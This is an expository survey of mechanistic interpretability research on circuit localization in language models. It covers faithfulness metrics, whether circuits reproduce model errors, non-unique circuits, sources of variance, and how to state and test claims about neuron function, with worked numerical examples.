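In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) report CPR scores as high as 3.54, reached on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B. Their method, GIM, adjusts gradients to account for self-repair. It averaged 2.13 on CPR, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task, but the two methods tied on CMD at 0.07. The CPR ranking puts connections that seem to hurt the task last, while the CMD ranking ignores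 sign and uses only size. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may do better on CPR because it better distinguishes helpful connections from harmful ones. If so, its high CPR comes partly from identifying opposing connections and leaving them out.

Edin and colleagues also object to CMD because a method that correctly finds a strong opposing component will add it to the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness and can increase the distance from 1. In the three-component example, A with N scores 0.67 and A with B scores 1.33. Both are equally far from 1, so choosing N over B doesn't improve a method's CMD. A good CMD therefore shows that a method's circuits match the model's average behaviour at many sizes, but not whether the method finds opposing components.

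### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

All these scores are averages over prompts. A capable model answers most prompts correctly, so a circuit can match the average without explaining any of the model's mistakes. For example, a component might usually lower the right answer's lead from 4 to 3, but lower it from 0.8 to −0.2 on a few difficult prompts. The model would get those prompts wrong because of this component, so a circuit that omits it would get them right.

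Zhang and colleagues test for this by splitting the prompts into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. They then count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. On an error, the circuit has to give the model's particular wrong answer. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts, and the researchers tested the four circuits on all of these and on 10,000 of the others:

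| Circuit | Model right, mean ablation | Model wrong, mean ablation | Model right, resampled | Model wrong, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With only two names to choose from, guessing would match half of the model's errors. Matching 11.4% of them means that the circuit gave the right name on almost nine in ten of the prompts that the model got wrong. The circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.96, which would normally count as excellent, but it reproduced fewer than one in six of the model's errors.

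Zhang and colleagues set up the automated methods to match the model's whole output distribution, including on prompts where the model was wrong, so the objective did not itself favour right answers. But errors made up only about 1% of the prompts used to find the circuits, so failing to reproduce them had little effect on the overall match. When the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

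The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits match them less often than correct answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the questions used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. This gap was absent in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, where the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation. That was partly because the circuit matched neither especially well.

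### Are errors just close calls?

When a model makes an error, its two best answers tend to have nearly equal logits. A small disturbance could flip such an answer, so a circuit might fail to reproduce the model's errors simply because they are fragile. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose gap between the two best logits was within 0.1 of the error's gap.

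For some circuits, close calls explained the whole difference between how often the circuit matched the model's correct answers and how often it matched its errors. One circuit in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all the model's correct answers to the difficult science questions, but only 46.7% of the close ones. It matched 54.9% of the errors, so it was no worse on errors than on equally close correct answers. Testing it only on errors would have suggested that it missed the cause of the mistakes, when it was unreliable on close calls in general.

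The indirect-object circuits still matched far more of the close correct answers than of the errors. With mean ablation, the circuit found by hand matched 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. The gap for EAP-IG narrowed more, from 57 to 40 percentage points with mean ablation and from 46 to 22 with resampled values. The comparison used 805 of the 884 errors, so it didn't depend on a few unusual cases. Close calls partly explain why circuits miss errors, but in this task the circuits also lack something that makes the model wrong.

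### Restoring the missing inputs

The circuit found by hand already includes both heads known to suppress the right name, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, so Zhang and colleagues searched for other heads to restore. They treated each combination of head and token position as a separate candidate, 3,574 in all, because a head can matter at one position and not at another. Their search rewarded additions that reproduced more errors, and penalised large additions and losses on correct answers.

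The larger circuit had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, these raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on the 225 prompts the model got wrong, but lowered it from 99.3% to 98.9% on those it got right. The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, about twice as much as before and more than the researchers had meant to allow.

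Two controls make it unlikely that the additions merely pushed the circuit towards wrong answers. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Adding a constant to the wrong name's logit, chosen to make the circuit lose as many correct answers as the additions did, reproduced only 20% of the errors. The additions also helped when the researchers switched to resampled values, raising agreement on errors from 41% to 61% and on correct answers from 91% to 98%.

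The researchers then traced how the restored heads produced the 137 recovered errors. They found two routes, and in both the restored heads change the inputs to heads that were already in the circuit.

One source of the errors is information about the object being given. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small predicts Courtney instead of Sara. Some heads in the circuit normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The restored heads add information about "bone" that changes the output of these steering heads, so the name movers attend more to Courtney and copy that name. Putting only this changed output into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

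To test the object's role, Zhang and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but replaced what the restored heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". This brought back the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the steering heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So most of the object's influence passes through the steering heads, but much of it takes another path. Nobody has yet worked out why "bone" makes the model choose the wrong name.

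The other route starts at the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents that name, which changes the keys that determine where later heads attend. In one example, the model chooses Vanessa when the right name is Katie. The changed keys favour Vanessa in two ways: they make a positive name mover attend less to Katie, so it adds less to Katie's logit, and they make a negative name mover attend more to Katie, so it subtracts more.

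Restoring only the name movers' keys at the correct name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while restoring their keys at any other position reproduced none. According to the copy suppression account, a negative head should suppress a name less when the name movers predict it less strongly. Here suppression increased as the positive heads' retrieval of the name weakened, so prediction strength can't be the only thing that determines how much a negative head suppresses.

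The original circuit contained the right suppressors but lacked some of the inputs that determine when they act strongly. A researcher could find every known opposing head in such a circuit and still be unable to explain the model's errors.

A circuit can reproduce a model's errors without containing the model's mechanism. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the difficult science questions, Zhang and colleagues fitted a constant for each answer option and added it to the circuit's output. This raised agreement on errors from 38.5% to 62.8% and also improved agreement on correct answers, although it put none of the model's missing parts back into the circuit. They recommend reporting agreement on correct and incorrect answers separately, at several circuit sizes, and treating error agreement as necessary but not sufficient.

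### Circuits made of single neurons

The circuits above treat each MLP layer as one block, so they can't show which neurons inside it help and which oppose. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do".

They treated a neuron at each token position as a separate unit and estimated how much it contributed to the right verb's lead over the wrong one. To do this, they multiplied the change in the neuron's activation when the subject switches between singular and plural by the slope of the lead with respect to that activation. An ordinary slope can mislead in a deep network, so they calculated it as if each nonlinear step were linear around the given sentence. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, mean-ablated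 the others in the original model, and repeated this for circuits of different sizes.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Earlier researchers had mostly built such circuits from the coordinates of each MLP layer's output, each of which combines contributions from all the layer's neurons. With a standard gradient method, those circuits needed about 100 times as many units.

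There are reasons to be cautious about the completeness result. Mueller and colleagues left this kind of score out of their benchmark because it is easy to reduce a model's performance without removing everything the model uses. For example, removing 200 important neurons may break verb agreement even if other neurons contribute to it. A helpful neuron and an opposing one can cancel, as B and N did in the three-component example, and then both scores look perfect even though the circuit omits the pair. The units here are all MLP neurons, so the scores don't test whether a circuit includes the right attention heads.

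Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 neurons and grouped 23 of the clearest under headings such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

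The rule for including a neuron in these circuits excluded opposing neurons. The researchers added up the logits of the five most likely next words and kept a neuron only if it contributed at least 0.5% of that total. This left out any neuron that lowered the total, no matter how strong its effect. The rule excludes neurons that work against "Austin", but it can also exclude neurons that help it. If "Dallas" is among the five words, a neuron that lowers only the "Dallas" logit makes "Austin" more likely but reduces the total. Ranking neurons by the size of their effect on the difference between the "Austin" and "Dallas" logits would allow both kinds to appear.

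## Whether the circuit found is the right one

Researchers often infer a neuron's function from its place in a circuit. If a neuron reads from a "Texas" group and feeds a "say a capital" group, they conclude that it helps turn the state into its capital. That conclusion depends on the circuit being right. A circuit can score well on the tests in the previous section and still not be the mechanism the model uses, because the wrong candidate can score highest and many different circuits can score equally well.

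### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs they would not normally receive. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion.

A suppressor is easy to misjudge for this reason. Suppose component A adds 4 to the right answer's lead and neuron N subtracts ReLU(3 − b), where b is a background signal that is always 2. N subtracts 1, so the full model's lead is 3. Compare two circuits of equal size that both leave out the source of b. One contains A and N, and the other contains A and Z, a neuron that does nothing on this task.

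| Circuit | Lead with b set to zero | Lead with b at its average |
|---|---|---|
| A and N | 1 | 3 |
| A and Z | 4 | 4 |

With zero ablation, the circuit without the suppressor N comes closer to the model's lead of 3 than the circuit with it. N is part of the mechanism, but zero ablation removes its background signal, so it subtracts three times too much. With mean ablation, the circuit that contains N matches the model exactly.

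Geng and colleagues looked for reversals like this in 14 tasks. Four of them, including the indirect-object task, use language models whose circuits researchers had already worked out. The other ten use small models built around a known mechanism. For each task, the team made candidate circuits of the same size by replacing parts of the known circuit, from a single part up to 75% of them, with parts from outside it.

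Each candidate circuit got two scores, faithfulness and a behavioural score, measured on separate sets of 100 prompts. Faithfulness here means how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. The behavioural score is how often the circuit gave the model's answer when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside it. In the Greater-Than task, where the model completes phrases like "from the year 1732 to the year 17", any later year counted as correct. A pair of circuits is misranked if the more faithful one has the lower behavioural score.

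On Greater-Than, faithfulness measured with resampling misranked 4.4% of circuit pairs. Measured with zero ablation on the same circuits, it misranked 53.4%, which is no better than picking a circuit at random. The average loss from a wrong choice also rose, from 1.2 to 25.5 percentage points on the yardstick.

Some of this increase arises because the reference measure also uses resampling. Faithfulness under zero ablation is therefore compared with a result from a different intervention, while faithfulness under resampling is compared with a result from the same one. A reference measure based on zero ablation might well have made resampling look worse. The experiment shows that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit looks best, but it doesn't show which value is right.

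Automated methods produced misranked pairs too. Geng and colleagues ran four methods 30 times on each task and compared equally sized circuits from the same method. These are the results under resampling for the four language-model tasks:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |

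These drops in score are small. Each of the 100 test prompts had three sources of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Chance probably explains some of these reversals. But among the altered circuits for the same four tasks, 333 of the 2,879 reversals under resampling lowered the score by at least five points.

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs of circuits that were ranked wrongly by faithfulness on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the intact model's signals to both circuits, like resetting b to 2 in the example. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair, and in 96 pairs at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

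This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but a close ranking has many chances to flip in 50 attempts. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring signals makes a ranking worse. Geng and colleagues also note that the restored signals may contain information the circuit couldn't compute by itself, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

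Published circuits aren't a reliable standard either. The circuit for completing Python documentation matched the model's answer on only 34% of test prompts, and three of the four automated methods did slightly better on average.

### Many perfect circuits in one small network

Better scoring would not show which circuit is the right one if several got perfect scores. A large model has too many circuits to list, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test them all. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits got every answer right.

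They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The average circuit had 536 consistent descriptions, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. To see how a single neuron can have several descriptions, suppose it has these activations:

| Inputs | Activation |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
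| 1 and 1 | 1.2 |

To call this neuron a gate, we have to choose a cut-off between "off" and "on". With a cut-off of 0.2 it is an OR gate, with 0.45 it copies the first input, and with 0.8 it is an AND gate. If its output weight is negative, the neuron pushes the output down, but we can't say whether it does so when either input is on, when the first is on, or only when both are. Méloux and colleagues didn't count descriptions as separate if they differed only in swapping 0 and 1, so their total doesn't come from describing the same neuron as detecting presence in one case and absence in another.

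Much of this ambiguity comes from forcing a graded activation into two categories. The four numbers in the table are the only complete description of the neuron on these inputs, but they don't help us choose among the 85 circuits.

A stricter test starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The algorithm passes if changing those neurons alters the network's output exactly as changing the values would alter the algorithm's result. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network. Both passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

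Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, even though the larger experiment counted only circuits that left out roughly 30% or more of the network. None of the networks had exactly one circuit with one description. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

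Further tests may narrow the choice of circuit without settling it. In an even smaller XOR network, with two neurons in each hidden layer, testing the two best circuits on noisy inputs and on inputs ten times larger than usual did not show which was better. Changing the neurons inside the circuits gave one of them a slight advantage. But setting the neurons outside either circuit to extreme values also changed the network's output, so neither circuit contained everything that could affect it. When the network was trained without noise, one of the leading circuits performed better on noisy inputs and another on unusually large ones.

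XOR has only four possible inputs, while a language model handles vastly more, which might rule out many of the alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be smaller in large models, but argue that someone would have to show this. They also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network, because any circuit that makes this possible is good enough. It matters more to someone who wants to know what a neuron does, since two circuits can give the same neuron different functions.

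### Several sets of neurons that change the same answer

Researchers have begun to look for alternatives like these in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different circuits perform nearly as well as the full model, and strongly non-unique if the two also share few connections. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a similar question about single neurons, using groups of 12 so that all 4,096 subsets of a group could be tested.

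Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

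Switching the answer rarely required the whole group of neurons. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer.

Simple addition can produce two separate sets of neurons that each switch the model's answer, even without two separate mechanisms. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, patching any four neurons switches the answer. There are 495 such sets, and up to three of them can have no neurons in common. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two.

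Yavuz's results look much like this. Separate sets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets in the typical case. So whether a neuron is "necessary" can depend on how close the model was to changing its answer, even if the neuron contributes the same amount each time.

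A group of neurons can also be important to an answer without carrying any information about it. When Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital from two options, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. From the zeroing result alone, a researcher might well have called them capital-city neurons.

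How much we can learn about a component from a circuit also depends on the component's size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of larger components were consistent within a task but overlapped heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Removing one of these circuits hurt performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Removing a circuit made of neurons hurt its own task far more than any other, but few neurons recurred across circuits for the same task. Finding a neuron in one circuit is therefore weak evidence that it has a regular role in the task.

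### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The variety of circuits may be less of a problem than it seems. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different connections can describe the same computation. They tested five Pythia models on copying. Each prompt was a list of random words in which an earlier sequence began to repeat, and the model had to continue it. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the next word should be D.

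The task stayed the same across five conditions, and only the frequency of the words in the training data varied. Four conditions each used one frequency band, and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers used ACDC to extract three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

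Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the extraction. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band had an overlap of only 39%, compared with an average of 37% for circuits from different bands. The low overlap between bands had at first suggested that the circuits specialised by frequency.

If the connections unique to one band handled words of that frequency, adding them to a circuit should help mainly with those words. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding them to the core shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the original band.

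In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Circuits from three repeated extractions also worked about equally well on each other's test prompts, although in the largest model only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three.

These tests might have been unable to detect specialisation. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuits extracted from these models differed in both structure and function.

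Bayat Makou and colleagues agree with Méloux and colleagues that one behaviour can have many valid circuits. But Méloux and colleagues treat the circuits as competing explanations, while Bayat Makou and colleagues treat them as interchangeable samples from a larger set. The second view is convincing for copying, where the circuits have much in common, but it may not hold for the XOR network, where different algorithms passed the same test.

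The evidence also reveals little about opposing components, because Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compared accuracy, which measures only whether the right word ranks first. A circuit can lose every component that suppresses the right word and still be perfectly accurate. ACDC can retain suppressors, but equal accuracy doesn't show that two circuits contain the same ones.

Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them, which can also hide differences between circuits. In the largest model, doing this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. For an opposing neuron, the extra connections may change the sign of its effect, since a neuron can help through one component it feeds into and hinder through another.

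### Why discovered circuits vary

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation: between samples of prompts, between wordings of a task, and between individual inputs.

They attribute some of the first kind to the way EAP-IG scores connections. EAP-IG changes the input gradually from one prompt to another, then multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope of the output. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change at each step by the slope at that step, and add up the results. The two methods can even give opposite signs. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 2 and then falls back to 1:

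| Step | Change in activation | Slope | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| 3 | −1 | +3 | −3 |

The products add up to −1, which is the activation's actual effect on the output. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, +1, by the average slope, 1.67, and gets +1.67. The circuits the new method found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and usually more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

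Wording had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups by sentence pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups.

A circuit found on one sentence can even have the opposite effect on another. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. The circuit found on that prompt gave them 7 points more. A circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" gave them 22 points less than the wrong ones.

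Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task, because a task can be worded in endless ways. They changed the pattern of the text, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the pattern, so this conclusion may be compatible with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* despite seeming to conflict with it. Most of the evidence about wording is low overlap between circuits, which in the copying task turned out not to mean different computations. The reversed verb is better evidence of a real difference, but it is only one example. Testing each pattern's circuits on all the other patterns would show how common such reversals are.

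The third kind of variation is the largest. Wu and colleagues measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1 on individual prompts. For one prompt, the distance was 0.267 with only 31 connections, then rose to around 80 as they added more.

Opposing contributions can easily produce such jumps. Suppose the full model has four connections that contribute 0.10, −0.09, 0.08 and −0.08, for a total of 0.01, and we add them to the circuit in that order:

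| Connections in the circuit | Circuit's effect | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.10 | 10 | 9 |
| First two | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| First three | 0.09 | 9 | 8 |
| All four | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit with two connections gets a perfect score because the effects of the missing connections happen to cancel. Adding a connection that the model uses makes the score much worse. The numbers are large because faithfulness divides by the full model's effect, which is tiny here. If the model's effect were 0.5, the same error of 0.08 would put faithfulness only 0.16 away from 1.

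Division by small numbers also explains most of the extreme scores that Wu and colleagues found, which usually came from prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others, so Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely harmless. They recommend summing the effects over all prompts before dividing, which gives prompts with tiny effects little weight.

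Pooling gives little weight to prompts where the total effect is tiny. That is sensible for measuring average behaviour, but a total effect can also be tiny because strong opposing contributions nearly cancel, and on those prompts a single suppressor can decide the answer.

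## How to state and test a claim about a neuron's function

The same neuron can improve a model's predictions on some prompts and worsen them on others, so anyone who describes its function has to say which prompts they mean. For example, a neuron might lower the score a language model gives to the word "red". To test it, researchers could collect passages in which "red" has already appeared, "red" is one of the model's two most likely next words, and one of those two words is correct.

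In 10% of these passages, the right word is "red", as in "The box is red and the lid is blue. The colour of the box is". In the other 90%, the text has repeated "red" but the right word is something else, as in "The red bus followed the red van to the", which continues with "station". To measure the neuron's effect, the researchers replace its activation with its average on ordinary text and let the later layers recompute. The effect is the right word's margin over the other candidate with the original activation, minus the margin with the replacement.

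| Passages | Share | Neuron's effect on the margin (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" is right | 10% | −0.30 | −0.36 to −0.24 |
| "Red" is wrong | 90% | +0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| All | 100% | +0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 |

The last row is 0.1 × (−0.30) + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.78.

A team with only the first kind of passage could correctly write, "When 'red' is the right answer, this neuron lowers the margin for 'red' by 0.30." Shortening this to "the neuron suppresses right answers" would give the wrong sign for the collection as a whole. A team with only the second kind could write, "When the text has repeated 'red' and 'red' is wrong, this neuron raises the right answer's margin by 0.90," but couldn't say that the neuron corrects mistakes in general.

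Even the overall sign depends on the mix of passages. If "red" is wrong in a share s of them, the average effect is 0.9s − 0.3(1 − s), which is negative whenever s is below 25%. So the qualified claim should give the two effects as well as their average:

> This neuron raises the correct word's margin by 0.78 logits on average (95% interval 0.73 to 0.83) on passages where "red" has already appeared and the model's two most likely next words are "red" and one other. The baseline for comparison sets the neuron to its average activation on ordinary text and lets all later layers recompute. The effect is +0.90 when "red" is wrong and −0.30 when it is right. The other neurons in its layer, taken together, have the opposite effect in both cases.

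This claim has six parts, and the sign can depend on any of them:

| Part of the claim | How it can affect the sign |
|---|---|
| Inputs covered | The neuron hurts in one group of passages and helps in the other. |
| Comparison group | The neuron is "opposite" only in relation to the rest of its layer. |
| Replacement value | On an input where the neuron is positive but below its average, mean ablation strengthens it and zero ablation weakens it. |
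| Paths included | The direct effect can differ from the total effect, partly because of self-repair. |
| Behaviour measured | The neuron lowers the "red" logit in both groups, but the right word's margin falls in one and rises in the other. |
| Size and uncertainty | If the interval includes zero, the sign is unknown. |

The researchers may suspect that the neuron prevents needless copying of "red". Their passages can't test this, because "red" has already appeared in all of them. They need sentences like "Ripe tomatoes are usually", where "red" is likely but has not appeared. If the neuron responds to copying, ablating it should change the margin by less than, say, 0.1 logits on such sentences. If the neuron lowers "red" by 0.30 there too, the explanation is wrong, because the neuron opposes "red" whether or not the model is copying it. The researchers should write down the prediction and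 the 0.1 limit before running the test.

### How certain the size is

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a measurement of this kind as an estimate of an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions. The choice of interventions can greatly affect the result. In one experiment, Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version that kept half of one layer's units. Asiaee copied some of these units' values from one image's run into another's in both networks, then checked whether the networks still agreed. With one simplification method, they agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

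For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of runs needed to estimate the average to within ε with 95% confidence:

n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

Guaranteeing an estimate to within ±0.05 takes 738 runs if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Many researchers instead stop when the results look convincing, which makes them more likely to mistake a chance result for a finding. With 2,000 runs, the guaranteed accuracy is about ±0.03 for a fixed plan and ±0.07 for someone who checks after every run. Asiaee also tried a method that allows constant checking and gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It gave about ±0.005 for circuits on the indirect-object task.

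Searching through many neurons also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 10,000 neurons that have no effect, about 250 will have a 95% interval entirely below zero and look like suppressors. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of components tested. Measuring the selected neurons again on new prompts is another good check.

Asiaee's score for activation patching counts any negative effect as zero, which would be a bad choice for opposite-sign neurons because a component that makes the answer worse gets the same score as one that does nothing. If a neuron's effect is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, its average effect is 0, but its average score would be 0.25. Allowing scores from −1 to 1 avoids the problem.

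A precise estimate can still support the wrong explanation. In Asiaee's tests, patching three heads recovered 96.4% of GPT-2 small's normal behaviour on the indirect-object task, and patching 13 recovered 97.2%. The circuit researchers found by hand has 26 heads, so a high and precise score for three of them doesn't mean that the others contribute nothing.

### Three levels of claim

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association claim is about a pattern that researchers observe without changing anything, such as the "red" neuron being active when "red" is likely. An intervention claim is about what happens on average when researchers change something, such as the effect of +0.78 above. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened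 in a single case, for example that the model would have written "red" on this passage if the neuron had been off.

Evidence for one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. The neuron could be active when "red" is likely but have no effect on the output. It could also raise the right word's margin on average without changing the model's answer on a given passage.

Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a single neuron on a single passage by running the passage again with the neuron off and seeing what the model predicts. As Asiaee notes, a network has no internal randomness, so the same input with the same intervention always gives the same result. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers mostly can't verify counterfactual claims, because doing so requires a model of everything that stays fixed, but this seems too pessimistic for such a narrow claim. Researchers have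 to say whether later layers recompute, since the answer may depend on it, and the result covers only the passage they tested.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a stronger claim than the method supported. In a typical case, researchers use activation patching, which shows the effect of an intervention, and then call what they found "the circuit", which implies that no other circuit could do the same. The percentage is rough because language models rated the claims, and different models given the same claims and instructions produced figures from 34% to 66%.

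The raters may have disagreed partly because these verbs have no settled meaning. Joshi and colleagues themselves put "encodes" at the highest level in their guide for raters and at the lowest level in their checklist for authors. It is therefore safer to describe the experiment than to rely on a verb. When a short phrase is necessary, these are reasonable matches:

| Wording | Evidence needed | Still unknown |
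|---|---|---|
| "Is active on X" | Activation records that include inputs without X | Whether X causes the activity |
| "Responds to X" | The activation changes when researchers add X to an input and leave the rest alone | Whether the output depends on it |
| "Writes against Y" | The output weights, and the sign of the activation on the inputs in question | Whether later layers erase or reverse the effect |
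| "Lowers Y on this task" | An intervention on the task's prompts, with a stated replacement value | The effect on other tasks |
| "Serves to do Z" | Interventions on varied text, and a rule for when the neuron acts that predicts new cases better than rival rules do | Why the neuron first formed |

### Testing a written explanation

Most descriptions of neurons are short phrases such as "years between 2000 and 2003". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) proposed two tests for such descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They applied both to a collection by Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to write explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

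The observational test checks whether the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. Precision is the share of covered phrases that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating phrases that the explanation covers. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the original project. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

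These explanations could get high scores because the original project tested each one on only ten texts, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random texts will almost never contain "2001", so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

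In their other test, Huang and colleagues check whether the model uses the neuron as the explanation suggests. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They run this prompt but give the neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran such tests on single neurons and on groups of up to a whole layer or more. Groups chosen by their GPT-4 explanations did about as well as random groups on most tasks, and the only exception was number-related neurons. Groups whose activations tracked the concept closely did much better. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this standard, still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron was enough.

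This is strong evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the individual neurons do nothing, because a neuron passes only if it changes the model's answer by itself. The "red" neuron would usually fail, since an effect of 0.30 or 0.90 logits changes the answer only when the two candidates are close. For such neurons, it is better to compare the predicted and actual changes in the margin. The observational test also needs adapting, because it counts a neuron as active only when its activation is above zero. If a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, the explanation should predict that adding the concept lowers the activation.

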